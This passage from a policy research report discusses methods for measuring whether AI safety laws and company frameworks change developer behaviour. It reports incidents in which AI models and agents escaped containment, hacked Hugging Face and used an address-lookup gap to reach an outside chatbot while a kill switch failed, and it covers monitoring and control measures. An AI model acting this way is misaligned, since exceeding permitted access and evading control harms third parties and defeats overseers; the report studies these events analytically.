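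New York and Illinois use the same thresholds as California (KPMG, *State AI Safety Laws*, 2026), so their laws provide new dates but no new comparison group. The governor of Illinois signed its law on 6 July 2026. Only Illinois's law requires an annual independent audit, starting in January 2028 according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty to file a disclosure statement with the state starts a year earlier, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois must publish a list of the large developers that have filed, which should make it easier to tell which companies the law covers.

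The EU's Code of Practice divides the leading developers better, because signing is voluntary. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories. Of the twelve developers with published frameworks, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed in full. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so a study of safety practices should count it as a signatory. G42, Magic, Meta, Naver and NVIDIA were not on the list. Euronews (2025) reported about 26 signatories at the start, so researchers should save a dated copy of the list.

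Meta still has to comply with the AI Act, so comparing it with OpenAI would measure the effect of complying through the Code, not the effect of regulation as a whole. Chinese developers have not signed the Code either, and some may fall below the American thresholds. But they answer to a different government, so their behavior is weak evidence of what American companies would have done without these rules.

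### How these comparisons could mislead

Developers choose whether to sign the Code. When Meta refused, its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Comparing signatories with other developers has the same selection problem as studies of voluntary pollution schemes, because signing changes the least for companies that already do most of what the Code requires.

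Developers can also change what they do before a law takes effect, as Anthropic did when it published its compliance framework ahead of SB 53. A researcher could use a baseline from before legislators introduced the bill in January 2025, but the longer gap would leave more time for other things to change.

Some companies respond late instead. *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026) examined California data brokers, which trade in personal information, before a reporting rule took effect in July 2025 and again 45 days afterwards. Only 9% fully complied, although brokers had known about the rule for more than three years. Some may still have been preparing their figures, so a single early check could underestimate the eventual response.

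Uncovered developers are also likely to imitate covered ones, which would narrow the gap between the two groups. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the three state laws to act as a national standard, since developers release the same models across the country.

An incident can affect every developer at once. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed escapes by their models days after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. None of these events triggered SB 53. If developers then improved their test environments, fear of another escape is a better explanation than SB 53.

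The incident may also change the law. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. If legislators agree, the new rule will probably take effect while developers are already fixing the problem, so a researcher who simply compared their practices before and after the rule would mistake those fixes for its effects.

### Outcomes that outsiders can code

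Researchers need outcomes that they can record in the same way for every developer, including those not covered by a law. The table lists four such outcomes.

| Outcome | How to code it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **System card on release day** | Days from the first customer's access to the first archived copy of the card | Some customers get access before the public does |
| **Risks tested** | For each risk, 0 if the card omits it, 1 if it only discusses it, 2 if it reports a test result | A token test scores the same as a thorough one |
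| **Days of outside testing** | Business days from the evaluators' first access to release | Ten people may do more in a week than one person in a month |
| **Results before internal use** | Yes if the developer had its main risk results before staff began using the model widely | Developers rarely publish both dates |

For the first outcome, coders can use SB 53's definition of release, which is making the model available to a third party for a purpose other than developing or evaluating it. For the second, the law names three kinds of catastrophic risk: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. Coders should record missing dates as missing, not as zero days.

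Outside testing is the most promising of the four because it is something developers do, and some system cards report how long it lasted. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that outside evaluators had one week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Anthropic released the first model before the Code existed and the second after signing it, so signing made no visible difference to the length of testing. However, this comparison covers only two releases by one developer, and the EU could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules on such models. A shortage of evaluators could also keep testing short. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), signatories to the Code must arrange independent evaluations only to the extent that they can find qualified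 assessors.

Whether results come before internal use matters most for the risk of an accident inside the company. But it is also the hardest variable to code, because developers report their internal-use risks to the state confidentially.

### What eight developers can show

Suppose a law covers three of eight developers, and a researcher records how many days of outside testing each developer added after the law took effect.

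- **Covered:** +9, +7, +4
- **Not covered:** +5, +3, +2, +1, 0

The covered developers added an average of 6.7 days and the others 2.2, so the difference-in-differences estimate is about 4.5 days. To see how easily chance could produce such a gap, the researcher can use a permutation test. If the law had no effect, each developer would have changed by the same amount whether or not the law covered it. The researcher can therefore reassign the label "covered" to every possible group of three and recalculate the gap each time. The number of possible groups is:

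N! / (k! × (N − k)!) = 8! / (3! × 5!) = 56

Only two of the 56 possible groups give a gap of at least 4.5 days. One is the group that the law actually covers, and the other replaces the developer that added four days with the one that added five. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the law did nothing, is 2/56, or about 0.036.

This test is one-sided because it counts only gaps in the expected direction. If the researcher also wants to allow for the possibility that the law reduced testing, a gap of 4.6 days in the other direction counts too. The p-value then becomes 3/56, or about 0.054, just above the usual 5% threshold.

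The smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1 divided by the number of groups. It occurs only when every covered developer improves more than every uncovered developer.

| Developers | Covered | Possible groups | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 3 | 56 | 0.018 |
| 12 | 7 | 792 | 0.0013 |

With five developers, two of them covered by the law, no result can be significant at the 5% level, however large the effect. A comparison between Meta and seven signatories can't reach that level either, because a comparison in which only one developer differs from the rest needs at least 20 developers. Small samples also easily miss real effects. With eight developers, there are 56 ways to choose which three are covered, and a result is significant only if the actual gap is one of the two largest of the 56. A non-significant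 result is therefore little evidence that the law did nothing.

The last row is for the EU Code. Seven of the twelve developers signed its safety chapter, a split that allows a much smaller p-value. But the comparison is worse, because the other five include a chip company and developers in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. A permutation test treats every group of seven as equally likely to have signed, as if the EU had chosen signatories by lottery. A tiny p-value could therefore mean that the Code worked or that more careful companies signed it.

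Researchers should also choose one main outcome in advance, as clinical trials do. With eight developers and three covered, testing all four outcomes would raise the chance of a false positive to about 14% if the outcomes were unrelated.

### Why more releases do not make more developers

Eight developers might release 80 models, and it is tempting to treat these as 80 observations. But models from one developer share the same managers, testers and policies, so the tenth release provides much less new information than the first. Statisticians adjust for this with:

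Effective sample = total releases / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of releases per developer, and ρ measures how similar one developer's releases are to each other, from 0 (no more similar than releases by different developers) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.8, the 80 releases give as much information as 80 / (1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 10, independent observations.

Studies of commitments also draw many data points from few developers. Zhu's 392 material changes to safety frameworks come from eight revisions by six developers. To compare narrative explanations with itemised changelogs, Zhu ran a permutation test on the eight revisions and got a p-value of 0.13. A test that counted every change separately gave 0.10, which overstates the precision. Neither result is statistically significant, but the gap between the two p-values can be much larger when companies differ more from each other.

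The same test applies to Zhu's comparison of revisions before and after SB 53 took effect, which comes closest to testing the law's effect. Of the 56 ways to choose which three revisions came first, 16 would show a rise in the average silent revision rate at least as large as the one observed, so the p-value is about 0.29. Even this calculation treats two revisions by the same developer as independent.

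### Comparisons inside one developer

Comparing parts of the same company rules out lasting differences between companies as an explanation for the results. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compared when each model reached the American, EU and British markets, so the developer and the model were the same in each comparison. Developers delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in Britain. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, particularly data protection law, and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any.

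This design can't measure safety testing, because a developer usually tests a model once and then releases the same model everywhere. But the results add to the doubts about comparing Meta with signatories. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, the highest rate of the four, so it may have had more trouble with European rules than its rivals for reasons unrelated to the Code.

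A researcher could instead compare risks within each system card. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, but not of social bias. If the law improved testing, the reported tests for catastrophic risks should improve more than those for bias. The researcher would count the developers for which this happened. If each developer were equally likely to show the larger improvement in either area without the law, the chance that all five developers showed it for catastrophic risks would be (1/2)⁵, or about 0.031. Five developers would therefore be enough to reach significance at the 5% level, provided they did not copy one another.

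Comparing weapons tests with bias tests could make the law look more effective than it was. A developer might make room for extra weapons tests by cutting its bias tests, much as companies shifted emissions to plants that didn't have to report. Developers might also have tested more for catastrophic risks without any law, because advanced models were becoming more dangerous.

### Building a comparison developer

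When one company is unlike any other, researchers can build a comparison for it from a weighted average of several others. This is called a synthetic control. Suppose a covered developer allowed 6, 8 and 10 days of outside testing for its last three models before a law. Uncovered developer B allowed 4, 6 and 8 days, and uncovered developer C allowed 10, 12 and 14. Giving B a weight of two thirds and C a weight of one third reproduces the covered developer's record exactly. If B then allows 9 days and C allows 15, the estimate for the covered developer without the law is:

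(2/3 × 9) + (1/3 × 15) = 11 days

If it actually allowed 16 days, the estimated effect is five days.

Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller used this method in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (2010) to study California's 1988 tobacco control programme. They built their comparison from 38 other states, then repeated the calculation for each of those states as if it had adopted the programme. California's result was the most extreme of the 39, which gives a p-value of 1/39, or about 0.026.

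AI research has no comparison group as large as the 38 states. With seven uncovered developers, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/8. A weighted average of those developers also can't match a covered developer that tests more than any of them. Researchers could still use the method to show which developers they are relying on and how well those developers matched the covered one before the law.

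### What regulators could collect

Regulators can collect data that outsiders can't. Singer and colleagues argue that SB 53 should produce evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. They identify choices that California still has to make, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. These choices will also affect whether anyone can measure the law's effects.

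The information that SB 53 requires is not designed for comparisons. From January 2027, the state must publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, but only with anonymised totals, so readers can't use it to compare developers. The law also provides no records from before it took effect.

California could ask developers for a short form for each model, giving the dates when outside testing started and ended, when the main risk results were ready, and when staff first used the model widely. It could request the same dates for models released in 2024 and 2025, and invite smaller developers to take part voluntarily. The earlier dates would provide a baseline and the smaller developers a comparison group, though those that agreed might be unusually careful. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and each year after that, whether to update the definitions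 that decide which developers the law covers. If legislators later lowered the revenue threshold, California would have records of how the newly covered developers that took part had behaved before the change.

Illinois could run a randomized study when its audits begin in 2028. It must have every large developer audited, so it can't leave some out as a comparison group. But if its rules allowed, it could randomly choose five of every ten commitments for closer examination and tell each developer in advance which ones. There are 252 ways to choose five from ten, so even two developers would give 63,504 equally likely combinations. The study would measure the effect of closer auditing, not of writing a framework, and developers might neglect the commitments that weren't chosen.

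## Tracing single decisions at AI developers

A randomized audit could show whether closer checking changes what developers do on average, but not why a particular developer delayed a model or dropped a promise. Political scientists often face questions like this, because nobody can rerun a war or an election. One of their methods is process tracing, which *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes as a systematic search for evidence that bears on the investigator's hypotheses.

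The investigator takes one decision, lists the possible explanations, works out what evidence each should have left behind, and looks for evidence that only one of them predicts. Suppose a developer delays a model by a month to add a safeguard. Its framework may have required the delay, or a large customer may have demanded the safeguard. Either would explain the delay, so the delay itself can't help us choose between them. But if staff were already citing the framework before the customer demanded the safeguard, the framework is the better explanation.

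### Ruling out an explanation or nearly proving it

Collier uses the term "hoop test" for a requirement that an explanation must meet to remain possible. His example comes from the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse trainer dies from a heavy blow to the head. One suspect owned a weapon that could have caused the wound. Holmes could have ruled him out if he had owned no such weapon, but owning one didn't make him guilty, and in fact the horse had killed the trainer. Passing a "smoking-gun test" nearly proves an explanation, but an explanation can fail one and still be true.

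A safety framework can have driven a decision only if the relevant requirement existed first, so checking whether it did is a hoop test. A smoking gun would be minutes showing that managers who wanted to release a model on schedule accepted a delay because the framework required it. Few companies would write that down, so a lack of such minutes proves little.

How much a piece of evidence should change our minds depends on how much likelier it is under one explanation than under the other:

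New odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the framework drove the decision / probability if it did not)

Suppose an investigator starts with even odds that the framework drove a decision, then finds an internal memo that gives the framework as the reason. If such a memo would exist in 60% of cases where the framework drove the decision and 20% of cases where it did not, finding one triples the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The table gives this and two other examples, all with invented numbers and even starting odds.

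| Evidence | Probability if the framework drove the decision | Probability if it did not | New probability if the evidence exists | New probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Memo citing the framework** | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |
| **Requirement older than the decision (hoop test)** | 98% | 50% | 66% | 4% |
| **Minutes of managers accepting a delay they opposed (smoking gun)** | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

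A second memo of the same strength would raise the probability from 75% to 90%, but only if its author had reached the conclusion independently. A company's announcements and its executives' interviews often repeat one account, so they should count as one piece of evidence. Companies also have a reason to credit their frameworks for decisions. If a company would publicly credit its framework 90% of the time when the framework had influenced the decision and 60% of the time when it hadn't, the company's statement would raise a 50% probability only to 60%.

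The most informative decisions are those where keeping a promise meant giving up something the developer wanted. If a promised test takes an afternoon, a careful developer would probably run it anyway, so running it doesn't show whether the promise mattered. If a developer gives up months of sales to keep a promise, its decision is much harder to explain without the promise. Cases where a developer drops a promise as it becomes harder to keep are just as informative.

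Several explanations can be true at once, and process tracing can't measure how much each contributed. According to *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a guide from the International Institute for Environment and Development, the method can show how and why a cause produced an effect but can't estimate an intervention's net effect. For example, an investigator could conclude that a framework helped bring about a safeguard without knowing how many extra days of work the framework caused.

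### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic matched levels of model capability to levels of protection. The third level, ASL-3, required strong protection against misuse, mainly by people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, and against the theft of model weights. Anthropic turned on these safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous answers, in May 2025. It says the policy gave it the incentive to develop them.

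This claim passes the hoop test, since the requirement predated the safeguards by 20 months. The most detailed testimony for it comes from Holden Karnofsky, who started advising Anthropic on the policy about a year after its adoption and joined full-time in January 2025. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak for weapons-related purposes without something much like the policy. He says researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy, and that it helped even more with coordination. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the company's products and keep their running costs low, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners that sold access to the models had to run the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities, and a public goal with the leadership's support made it harder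 for them to put the work off.

Karnofsky helped invent this kind of policy, so he has a reason to think it worked. But he criticises much of the old policy and is unsure whether the classifiers deserved all the effort that went into them.

Anthropic's choice of security work is better evidence. Its policy emphasised protecting model weights, and the company concentrated on that, particularly on limiting how much data could leave its systems. A company that was simply worried about security would probably have fixed weaknesses of many kinds. Karnofsky, one of the policy's main advocates, now fears that Anthropic's focus led it to neglect more ordinary security work. It is hard to explain why staff would follow priorities that he came to doubt unless the policy was influencing them.

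Anthropic also acted on ambiguous evidence. It turned on ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good case that the biological risk was low. More than nine months later, after supporting a large laboratory trial, it still had no convincing evidence that the risk was high. Waiting would have been easier without a written threshold.

OpenAI's behaviour weakens the case somewhat. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, the company announced plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and extra security controls, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI took similar steps within about a month of each other, as we would expect if both were reacting to the same advance in model capabilities. But OpenAI had a framework too, and Anthropic believes its own policy encouraged OpenAI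 to write one, so OpenAI's behaviour can't show what Anthropic would have done without one. A developer with equally capable models and no biological threshold would be a much better comparison.

The classifiers had a moderate commercial cost. They used computing power and annoyed some customers, but Anthropic describes the burden on its operations as reasonable. They were missing from contractors' platforms for 11 months, apparently by mistake, so their absence is weak evidence about the company's motives. The policy probably made the safeguards stronger, though Anthropic might have built weaker ones without it.

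Karnofsky also describes how writing a safety report affected staff at Anthropic. When the company turned on ASL-3, it published a report arguing that its safeguards met the standard. To write it, staff had to collect information from many parts of the company, which showed them where the protections were weakest. Later, when someone proposed exempting a customer or changing how a classifier worked, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. The experiments on model cards could not test for this kind of pressure because their participants never had to defend a later decision.

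Comparing Anthropic's research plans from before and after September 2023 would settle most of the question. If they showed that managers moved people onto classifiers to meet the ASL-3 standard, the policy would be the cause of that move. The best witness would be someone from sales or product development who wanted weaker classifiers and lost the argument because of the policy.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

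The next levels of the policy would have been far more burdensome. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within about two years. Most people took the policy to mean that the company would then have to protect its weights against state-backed hackers. He saw no realistic way to do that in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting its products so severely that the effect would be similar.

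In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with the narrower promises in version 3.0. It gave three reasons:

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared.
- **Politics.** Anthropic had hoped that governments would act once models became dangerous enough. Federal policy had instead moved towards competitiveness and growth.
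- **Safeguards that one company can't build alone.** Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

These reasons rest on an argument about rivals. As Williams and Freund summarise it, Anthropic believes that if it slowed down while others didn't, it would fall behind and less responsible developers would lead. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

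Gallagher attributes the change to commercial pressure, citing a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht. They expected companies to discard such policies once the policies became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced returns. Commercial pressure fits the timing well, since Anthropic dropped the commitment as it was becoming expensive. But the company's own explanation also fits the timing, because a flaw in the higher levels would become pressing only as models approached them.

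Karnofsky's account differs a little from the company's. He had pushed for the change for about a year, mainly to correct mistakes in the policy's design, and says the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. He also writes that a voluntary pause was never a main goal of such policies. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. Karnofsky's account is therefore better evidence of how the policy worked in 2025 than of what Anthropic meant in 2023.

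His strongest testimony is about how the promise affected risk assessment. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required a unilateral pause or slowdown, which could have done the company great damage and, in his view, little public good. He said this created pressure to play down what models could do. He felt similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think Anthropic gave in. If he is right about the pressure, the promise had a harmful influence on Anthropic's work even though the company never had to carry it out.

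If this account is right, Anthropic should have become more willing to declare a threshold met once doing so no longer led to a pause. In November 2026, it announced that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. But its models had improved greatly by then, and METR had published its finding that an earlier warning threshold might already have been crossed, so the announcement is weak evidence for the account. The reassuring tone also continued at first. Anthropic published the Risk Report with the flawed staff survey alongside version 3.0, though it must have prepared much of that report under the old policy.

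Whatever the motive, the episode is strong evidence that the promise could not have held Anthropic back for long once a pause looked expensive. It also suggests that the promise constrained the company somewhat, because if Anthropic had expected to ignore it without consequences, it could have left the text alone and avoided the criticism.

To decide between the explanations, an investigator would need the 2025 drafts of Anthropic's capability assessments, with reviewers' comments, and the papers its leaders read before approving version 3.0. Extensive discussion of lost revenue in these documents would support the commercial explanation. If they show that staff softened their findings to avoid triggering the higher levels, that would support Karnofsky's explanation, but it would also mean he was too generous about the results. The staff who drafted the assessments would be better witnesses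 than the people who designed the new policy.

### Why OpenAI slowed down in 2026

OpenAI restricted or paused its work several times in the months after its agents hacked Hugging Face. The hack, the company's *Preparedness Framework* and government pressure could each explain this, so it helps to examine each decision separately.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| **July** | Stopped research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access |
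| **7 August** | Said it couldn't rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, was Critical for cybersecurity, and paused work on it that lacked stricter controls |
| **18 August** | Announced a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| **1 September** | Rated Astra Critical |
| **3 September** | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| **20 September to 1 October** | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |
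| **18 November** | Published a document on how it manages risk from training to release |

The July stop was a response to the hack. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the stop came immediately after the incident. OpenAI began its security response on 5 July, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, and told the public more than two weeks later. If "immediately" is accurate, public criticism can't have caused the stop. The framework doesn't explain it either, because the stop applied to frontier models generally, not only to those with a particular rating.

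**The dispute over the July models**

Under the framework, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a goal. The framework requires development to halt in either case.

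On 25 July, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* that several experts thought the models had met the criteria. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it looked "awfully like" the internal model had met them. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, agreed that it had on a plain reading, but noted that "all severity levels" might require deeper flaws than the agents had exploited, such as one that gives control of a computer's operating system.

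Breaking into one company is also poor evidence that a model can break into many critical systems. The second route fits better, since the agents worked towards a goal for days without guidance, but it depends on whether Hugging Face was a well-defended target. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's question about the rating. In its August statement, it said it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, High, but it didn't separately discuss the unreleased research model that had done most of the hacking. We would expect a company that was following its framework closely to explain that rating, so the framework is a poor explanation of OpenAI's behaviour in July.

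The framework best explains the restrictions on Astra. Astra had played no part in the hack, and OpenAI announced the restrictions the day after concluding from its evaluations that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating. After the hack, OpenAI had required its new monitoring for training and evaluations that involved tools, for every model at least as capable as Sol. After 7 August, it extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. The framework therefore seems to explain the extra monitoring of Astra, while the hack explains the general requirement.

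The hack may still have influenced the Astra decision. OpenAI had just refused to say whether its escaped models were Critical and would have found it awkward to give the next model the benefit of the doubt.

OpenAI's two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and feedback, on the latest models it intended to release. The dates provide a hoop test of whether OpenAI's conclusion about Astra caused the pause. On 18 August, OpenAI described the pause in the past tense. If it had finished by then, it must have started by 4 August, at least two days before OpenAI reached its conclusion on the night of 6 August. In that case, the conclusion can't have caused the pause, although early test results might have. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, both of which the hack had shown to be weak.

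OpenAI's own accounts vary. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Three weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported that the company said it had paused some training in response to the incident, and that the evidence about Astra had triggered further restrictions. The statements may both be true, because the first is about the safeguards and the second is about the pause, but the second fits the dates better.

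The pause burdened OpenAI's work enough to be informative. OpenAI reported delays to its research and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the models it monitored. But smaller training runs and product work continued. OpenAI also wrote that it needed an approach beyond the current framework, which suggests that the framework had not called for all of these measures.

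OpenAI rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released it two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), so the rating itself can have delayed the release very little. OpenAI had already borne most of the burden in August, when it acted as though Astra might be Critical without yet saying that it was. Acting before giving the rating may have been sensible caution, or OpenAI may have held back the formal rating until the duty to halt development no longer mattered. Knowing when its evaluators became confident would help to tell which.

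Still, OpenAI did declare its highest cybersecurity threshold, the kind of declaration Karnofsky says Anthropic felt pressure to avoid. A likely reason is that OpenAI could meet its requirements in weeks, while Anthropic might have needed years. Karnofsky concluded that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable.

**The September pause** was a response to another escape. On 20 September, a research model used a gap in the system that translates internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. In August, OpenAI had written that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. So apparently the new monitoring worked, but staff missed the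 promised deadline for stopping. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed.

No capability threshold was involved, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for this kind of situation. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of frontier training runs before continuing them, and said it was working on a framework for this. Here the document came after the change in conduct, but an investigator who looked only at the finished framework and OpenAI's later practice could easily get the order wrong.

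Regulators are a weaker explanation for all of these steps. A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about its plan to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and the government was still working out how to review models before release. California considered the hack below its reporting threshold. In its August statements, OpenAI cited the *Preparedness Framework* rather than the document it had written for California and the EU. But OpenAI may have acted partly to discourage stricter laws. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) describes growing efforts in Congress to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

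Legal pressure better explains when OpenAI published its account. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* appeared on 18 November, two days after California sued the company. Most of the measures in it were older, so the lawsuit can't have caused them. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI says in the document that it tightened requirements for training, testing and release because of the July hack. It also describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds, even if a researcher's own program has no way to stop it. That would directly address the September failure.

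The records that would settle this case probably exist. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its leaders, recommends safeguards under the framework, senior executives accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. An investigator would want the group's dated recommendations from July to September, the order that started the two-week pause, and testimony from whoever gave it. If the August recommendation cites the Critical threshold and executives rejected a less burdensome option because of it, the framework changed what OpenAI did with Astra. If security staff had already planned the same restrictions for Astra before anyone evaluated it, the framework probably changed only what OpenAI called them.
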